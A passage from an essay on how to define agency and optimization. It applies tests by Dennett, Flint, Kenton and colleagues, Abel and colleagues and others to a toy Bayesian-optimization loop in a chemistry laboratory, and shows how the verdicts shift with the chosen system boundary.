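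Yudkowsky's partial reply resembles Dennett's about the lectern. Nobody needs to say that a coin that always lands heads wants heads, and the same applies to the cap and the jammed pump. Like Dennett, he thinks talk of goals is worthwhile when an observer can foresee the end result but not the steps to it, so the verdict depends on the observer.

Flint excludes the cap without appealing to an observer, because the cap's target set is no smaller than its basin. The water starts inside the bottle, and a molecule that escapes doesn't go back. Filan thinks agency is a fact about a system's internal workings. Demski quotes a similar definition from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, in which an optimizer searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. The loop meets this definition because its program scores all eight settings.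 The frozen loop also meets it, since it keeps scoring them with an outdated model. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* notes that internal search may fail to optimize anything in the world if the model behind it is wrong.

Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* gives the opposite kind of counterexample to the same kind of definition, with optimizers that fail to meet it. In a laboratory version, a chemist might be ready to switch the robot to setting 6 if the loop doesn't find it. Removing the loop would not change the outcome, even though the loop finds setting 6 by its own search.

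The ball in a valley satisfies Flint's definition, and Flint accepts this. Optimization is a matter of degree on this account, and the ball optimizes a little. It recovers from a push but not from a barrier in its way. A robot designed to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, so adding the robot makes the system more robust.

Yudkowsky likewise counts evolution as a powerful optimization process, though a stupid one by human standards, because it uses far more time and material than an engineer would. Demski classes evolution as selection. These examples show that a high score on a measure of optimization can't establish agency, though they aren't a flaw in the measure itself.

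### Optimization without agency?

Flint makes this distinction explicitly, treating goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems. A tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent. It grows toward full size from a seed, and does so again after losing branches, but it has no separate part that optimizes the rest.

The loop can arguably be classed with the tree, because optimization power requires no claim about beliefs or wants, and the loop can vary only the settings on its list. Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* suggests that powerful systems might be safer if they optimized along only a few dimensions of the world. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimization across domains, and the loop has only one domain.

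But the loop has the properties that separate an agent from the tree, namely a distinct controller, a model of its surroundings and an objective that anyone can change with one edit. Flint suggests that being retargetable in this way may be a sign of something like agency. Demski considers a controller "clearly 'agent-like'" when it uses search internally, as a chess program does, and thinks that systems start to seem agent-like before that stage. The eight-setting loop searches its model before every query.

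The loop is a much weaker optimizer than the tree. A tree cut down at the base can grow a new trunk, but a single wrong entry in the record leaves the loop permanently at an inferior setting. "Optimization without agency" therefore misclassifies the loop, which is more like an agent than a tree is but recovers less well from disturbance.

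## How the verdict changes with the system boundary

A tree has no separate controller, but an experiment loop has several parts that could count as one. As Kenton and colleagues point out, Flint's definition leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which part is its environment. The tests so far have mostly treated the software and its data record as the system. An observer can rerun them on five different systems:

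- the acquisition rule alone, which receives the data record as an input, recomputes the surrogate model from it and returns a query
- the software with its memory, so that the record is inside the system and only readings come in
- the software, robot and instrument, so that the system makes real mixtures and only the chemistry is outside
- all of these plus the chemist
- a frozen loop, whose surrogate model stopped taking in results after the loop settled at setting 6

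To give the chemist something to choose, suppose they picked the eight settings from 1,024 possible mixtures and setting 6 is the best of all 1,024. The table gives the new results, which are for the original surface unless a row names another.

| Test | Rule alone | Software with memory | Software, robot and instrument | Plus the chemist | Frozen loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance: endpoints predicted from the goal, on three surfaces | 19 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
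| Agents and devices: probability of "agent" | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.9997 | 0.97 |
| Goal-directedness once settled, original or reversed surface (nats) | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 6.93 | 0.24 |
| Causal test | No agent | Agent pursuing the reading | Agent pursuing the true outcome | One agent or two | No agent |
| Beliefs plus optimal choice, for the total outcome | No beliefs of its own | Fails on optimality | Fails on optimality | Can't be checked | Passes |
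| Optimization power (bits) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Optimization power after the surface reverses (bits) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 0.42 |

### Tests that use only behavior

Four of the tests depend only on which settings the system chooses. The rule, the software and the robot all produce the same sequence, so these tests give all three the same verdict as long as the equipment works. The device description is unaffected even if its table is keyed on the whole record instead of the last query. The five queries still have a probability of 1/7680, because without noise the record stops changing when the loop settles.

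When a pump breaks, the verdict depends on whether the observer draws the system boundary around the robot or the software. If the pump jams at setting 6, every reading is 2 whatever the software requests, so the software keeps requesting setting 1. With the boundary around the robot, the observer sees five mixtures at setting 6, and the probability of "agent" is 0.99. With the boundary around the software, the observer sees five requests for setting 1. No request can be better than another, so the informed agent's goal gives each a probability of 1/8. The probability of all five is then 1/32,768, compared with 1/792 under the device table, and the probability of "agent" falls to 0.02.

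Including the chemist adds the list of eight mixtures to the choices that need explaining. One in every 128 possible lists contains the best mixture, so a good list is 128 times as probable under a goal as under a device table with no earlier lists to learn from. After a correction for the extra step in the error rate, the odds in favor of "agent" rise from about 37 to 1 to about 3,344 to 1. The goal-directedness score rises from ln 8 to ln 1,024 because the system now ends on one mixture out of 1,024. The number of predicted endpoints doesn't change, but the goal now also predicts that someone will repair a jammed pump.

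The frozen loop has the same record as the working one, so it also gets 0.97. It does worse when the surface can change. It stays at setting 6 on all three surfaces used to test the intentional stance, and setting 6 is best on only one of them. Its goal-directedness score is 0.24, the same as the stuck pump's.

### A loop that passes only after someone freezes it

Biehl and Virgo's test for beliefs and optimal choice gives the oddest results as the boundary changes. The acquisition rule alone keeps no state between queries, so any beliefs belong to the experiment record outside it. If the boundary includes the chemist, nobody can run the test, because the chemist's internal state can't be read out.

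The working software fails because the definition covers every record it could hold, and the software stops exploring too soon on some of them. The frozen loop can hold only one record. Its model predicts a reading of 2 at setting 6 with certainty, the reading is 2, and Bayes' rule leaves the beliefs unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating setting 6 is also the best choice given those beliefs. Trying any other setting would lose at least 1.05 on that experiment, and even full knowledge of the untried settings would gain at most 0.83 over all the later ones. The loop therefore meets both conditions only after someone disables its learning.

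### Where the record goes

The causal test is the most sensitive to the boundary. Suppose the observer's graph shows the data record as its own variable, between the readings and the next query. A new response surface changes the record, which changes the query, but the program that turns records into queries stays the same. Algorithm 1 finds nothing that changes the query's mechanism, so Algorithm 2 finds no decision. Kenton and colleagues give a similar example, a chain in which X affects Y and Y affects Z, where the correct number of agents is zero.

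If the observer treats the record of past experiments as part of the rule for choosing the next one, as Kenton and colleagues do in their bandit example, the mechanism becomes the setting on which the loop settles. That setting responds to changes in the surface being optimized, so the loop counts as an agent. A graph that keeps the record separate describes the same program. For some programs, a more detailed graph contains more than one agent. Kenton and colleagues analyze a learning system with two parts, a critic that estimates the reward of each action and an actor that takes the action with the highest estimate. The detailed graph contains two agents with different utilities, since the actor pursues the critic's estimate and the critic pursues accuracy. A coarser graph contains one agent that pursues the reward, and they accept this as accurate too. But they reject a graph that treats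 only the critic as an agent, because it implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world.

The surrogate model resembles the critic, and the acquisition rule resembles the actor. In the eight-setting example, however, a person fixed both in advance, so the finer graph contains no agents rather than two. The warning about the critic still applies. An observer who looked only at the surrogate model would conclude that the software aims for accurate predictions and not for high outcomes.

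Moving the instrument inside the boundary changes the loop's apparent goal. The instrument's reading becomes an internal signal, so the observer's graph contains only the mixture and its true outcome. Kenton and colleagues explain that when a graph leaves out a utility, the variables that directly affect it are labeled as utilities instead. With the reading left out, Algorithm 2 labels the true outcome as the utility.

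With the instrument that reads 3 too high at setting 8, this wider system isn't an agent. To check the no-effect condition, the observer gives every mixture the same true outcome. The loop stays at setting 1 if that outcome is 2, but it settles at setting 8 if the outcome is −1, because the faulty instrument still reads 2 there. The loop therefore responds to an outcome that it can't affect, and Algorithm 1 removes the terminal mark. If the boundary is drawn around the software alone, the fault is part of the surroundings, and the loop remains an agent that pursues the reading.

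### The designer and the blueprint

A frozen loop is no longer an agent because the setting it settled on can't respond to a new surface. Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on a thermostat. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps working as before, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Most reinforcement learning policies are similar, since training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy usually doesn't adapt.

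A frozen loop is a small version of a trained policy. Reversing the surface from the start of the campaign makes the loop settle and freeze at setting 3, while reversing it after the freeze leaves the loop at 6. The verdict therefore depends on whether the system includes the search before the freeze. Kenton and colleagues admit that considering a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

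Their example of a thermometer shows how leaving the creator out of the graph can move the label without removing it. A designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are correct or not. Three modellers draw this system with different variables:

| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
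| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Kenton and colleagues find it reasonable to label a thermometer a chance variable, a decision or a utility, depending on what the modeller includes. If temperature were measured on another scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint and the workshop would build a different thermometer. A modeller who leaves out the blueprint sees only that the thermometer changes with the scale, and so labels the thermometer as the decision.

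The same thing can happen with a frozen loop. Suppose a chemist chooses the setting at which to freeze it, and would choose a different one if the surface were different. In a graph that contains only the frozen setting and its outcome, the setting changes with the surface, so the algorithm labels it a decision, even though the adaptation comes from the chemist, who isn't in the graph.

### One agent or two?

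When the chemist is in the graph and has the same goal as the loop, Algorithm 2 merges them into one agent, as it does a person and a robot with a shared utility. This happens if the chemist's choice of list and the loop's choice of query both respond to the true outcome for its own sake.

Kenton and colleagues present this as a known failure. In their example, an assistance game, the person knows what they want and the robot has to infer it from the person's actions. They believe Algorithm 1 draws the right causal graph for this game. They suggest a later version of Algorithm 2 might tell the two apart by checking whether the decision rules depend on one another in a cycle, but they don't develop the idea.

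In a laboratory, the algorithm merges the chemist and the loop into one agent if the graph contains only the true outcome. If the graph also has a variable for the instrument's reading, the algorithm finds two agents with separate utilities, because the chemist's decisions respond to the true outcome and the loop's respond to the reading.

Counting the chemist and the loop as one agent need not be a mistake. Jørgensen and colleagues take a group to be a collective agent if describing it as one helps predict the group's behavior, even if its members have no mental models of one another. By that standard, the chemist and the loop could count as one agent for predicting which mixture the laboratory finally reports. They could count as two for predicting what happens when the instrument fails, because only the chemist would then leave setting 8.

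### The chemist's seven bits

Optimization power is the easiest measure to divide among the parts. The whole system finds the best of 1,024 mixtures, so its power is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The loop contributes 3 of these by finding the best of the eight mixtures on the chemist's list. The chemist contributes the other 7 by choosing a list that includes the best mixture, which a random list of eight would do only one time in 128, and log₂ 128 = 7.

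A longer list would give the loop more of the credit. If the chemist had supplied 64 mixtures and the loop had still found the best one, the chemist would get 4 bits and the loop 6. With all 1,024 mixtures on the list, the loop would get all 10 bits, although it would probably need many more experiments.

The loop's 3 bits don't depend on the quality of the list. If the best mixture on the list ranked only 500th out of 1,024, the loop would still score 3 bits for finding it, but the whole system would score 1.03, so the chemist's share would be −1.97 bits. An evaluation of the software alone would show a perfect search whether the list was good or poor.

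The chemist's share can also include luck. The best of eight random mixtures is worth about 3.9 bits on average, so a chemist who chose the list at random would still get about 0.9 bits after the loop's 3 are subtracted. A fairer estimate of the chemist's skill in the original case would be about 6 bits.

### Four choices that make up a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that changes like those in the table are unavoidable. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behavior in pursuit of them. They argue that checking each condition requires first making a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

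The boundary is the most obvious of these choices. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may be part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, a laboratory robot is a tool outside the system when an observer asks how well the software searches, and part of the system when the observer asks whether the laboratory made the right mixture.

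To identify the source of an action, an observer has to choose which causal variables to consider. A wall knocked down by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its own fall, because the energy came from the ball. In a Bayesian-optimization loop, the source of a query depends on how the observer treats the record of past experiments. The query comes from inside the loop if the record is memory and from outside if it is an input.

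Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, measured this as a matter of degree. They evolved simulated creatures for 30,000 generations to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Each creature had at most two sensors, two motors and four internal nodes. The researchers calculated how strongly the sensors and the internal nodes had caused each movement. The internal nodes accounted for a larger share in successful creatures with one sensor than in those with two, as expected if memory had to make up for missing information. The measure still needs a boundary, because someone has to decide which nodes are sensors. If a loop's queries are traced back far enough, some of their causes also lie outside it, in the readings and the chemist's choice of starting point.

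A test that attributes goals needs a principle that rules out empty ones. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° can be described as wanting 20°. A reward of zero for everything fits any behavior, because it makes all actions equally good. The tests exclude such goals in different ways, including prior weights, a comparison with random choice and a check for adaptation. This difference is one reason they disagree about a jammed pump.

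Whether a loop is adaptive depends on which changes in behavior the observer counts. The eight-setting loop moves to setting 6 after the reading at setting 8, so it is adaptive if any change in output counts. It is not adaptive if only a change in the program counts, because the same record always produces the same query. A laboratory loop that re-estimates its kernel changes more than its record, but the code that does this is also fixed.

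Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical and offer no formal proof or mathematical definition of a frame. Their argument shows that some choice of frame can change the verdict on almost any system, but not that every reasonable choice does. The frozen loop fails the causal test with or without the robot and instrument. The verdict changes only when the system includes the search before the freeze or a person who would update the loop. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest the one that predicts or explains best, which would extend Dennett's standard from goals to boundaries.

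### What stays the same

Part of the argument rests on an earlier reinforcement learning result from *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019). The paper considers programs that learn to play video games and shrink each screen image before processing it. The shrinking step can count as part of the program or part of the game. This choice doesn't affect what a fixed program does, but it changes the best score obtainable from each state, because the states are sharp images if the shrinking belongs to the program and blurred ones if it belongs to the game.

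In a smaller example from Jiang, two situations are equally common and allow only one action, which earns 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. A program estimates a reward of 0.5 for both. This estimate is exactly right if the boundary hides the difference between the situations, but off by 0.5 every time if the boundary reveals it. A standard theorem then guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 when the difference is hidden and at least −0.5 when it is revealed, although the program, its data and the true average of 0.5 are the same in both cases.

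Jiang lists the quantities that depend on the boundary, including the value of each state and the optimal policy. The average return of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary, because anyone can estimate that return by running the policy many times.

Moving the system boundary changes some of the eight-setting loop's quantities but not others. The average outcome of queries 2 to 6 is 1.6 wherever the boundary lies. The best achievable average is lower if the system has only its record than if it also knows the surface, so the loop's ratio of 0.75 for using its abilities depends on the boundary.

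If someone reverses the surface after the loops have settled, outcomes recover for the working loop but not for the frozen one, whose updates have stopped. An observer can credit the recovery to the rule, the software or the laboratory, but the choice of boundary doesn't change the outcomes. If a chemist notices the frozen loop's poor results and restarts its updates, any improvement comes from that action, not from redrawing the boundary.

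An observer can also count people as part of the environment instead of the system without changing the loop's behavior. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, studies several learners in one environment. If the others keep their policies fixed during an episode, an observer can treat them as part of one learner's environment without changing that learner's actions or average return. In a laboratory, this covers a chemist who sets a target and keeps it for the whole campaign. If the chemist learns from each campaign and changes the target before the next, the software's task changes between campaigns. The chemist, software and equipment together may still follow fixed rules, so whether the task has changed depends on the boundary.

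### Is agency then only a matter of perspective?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and therefore not objective. They study systems including lab-grown networks of neurons. A verdict on agency might influence ethical decisions about these networks, but it would be of little use if it changed with the observer.

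One reply is that a relative property can still be objective. A passenger's speed relative to the train differs from their speed relative to the ground, but two people who measure it against the same thing will get the same number. Two observers who agree on the boundary, the test and the possible surfaces must both give the frozen loop a score of 0.24. The statement "the loop is an agent" is incomplete without those details, but it is objectively true or false once they are specified.

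The verdict under Kagan and colleagues' alternative also depends on the boundary. They sort systems into three classes by how they process information, and propose that only the highest class can have agency. Class I systems react without memory. Class II systems have memory but combine new and old information by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes the rule. The acquisition rule alone has no memory, so it is Class I. The eight-setting software has memory and a fixed rule, so it is Class II. A laboratory loop that re-estimates its kernel could be Class III, as could a fixed loop together with a chemist who adjusts its parameters between campaigns.

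The paper also classifies thermostats inconsistently. It lists "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" under Class II, but bang-bang control is the engineering term for on/off control. It acknowledges that the boundary between a system and its environment can be fuzzy, especially when one system contains another. An experiment loop inside a laboratory is such a case.

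A related worry is that someone has to draw the boundary. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) warns of an infinite regress if defining a system always requires an external agent, since that agent would need another to define it. The regress is a serious problem if a thing becomes an agent when someone draws a boundary around it. It is less serious if agency is relative to each possible boundary, because the results for all five systems in the table then hold whether or not anyone calculates them.

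### What people decided in the dye laboratory

For laboratories, where to draw the boundary also depends on who does the work. Volk and Abolhasani (2024) distinguish four levels of autonomy in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs in chemistry and materials science*. In a piecewise laboratory, a person transfers results from the equipment to the software and the software's chosen experiments back to the equipment. In a semi-closed loop, the two communicate directly, but a person still performs some steps, such as resetting the equipment. A closed loop runs its experiments without human intervention. A self-motivated laboratory would also set its own scientific objectives, but Volk and Abolhasani knew of none.

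The software chooses queries in the same way at the piecewise, semi-closed and closed levels, which differ in who does the work between queries. The eight-setting software would therefore make the same queries at all three, and the tests would give it the same verdicts. A wider boundary around the software, robot and instrument is harder to draw, because in a piecewise laboratory they form a working system only with the person who carries the numbers. Only a self-motivated laboratory would take over the chemist's role of choosing what to look for.

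In Qin and colleagues' dye campaigns, software chose most of the experiments, but people wrote and tuned the optimizer and chose the task, the targets, the error measure and the budget.

If the robot could dispense in one-microlitre steps, finding the single best mixture would count as 21.3 bits. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for the people's choices of dyes, targets and error measures, because there is no list of the alternatives. The chemist's 7 bits in the eight-setting example depend on knowing that there were 1,024 candidates.

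A more practical way to assign credit is to swap one part and keep the others. Qin and colleagues replaced the optimizer with a language model and kept the same robot, instrument and targets. The language model did better, which is evidence about the part that chose the mixtures, though weak evidence because there were so few campaigns. The comparison doesn't settle who was responsible for the optimizer's failure on the third target. The search got stuck in a narrow region, and if the system includes the people as well as the software, it also chose the parameters and budget for that search.
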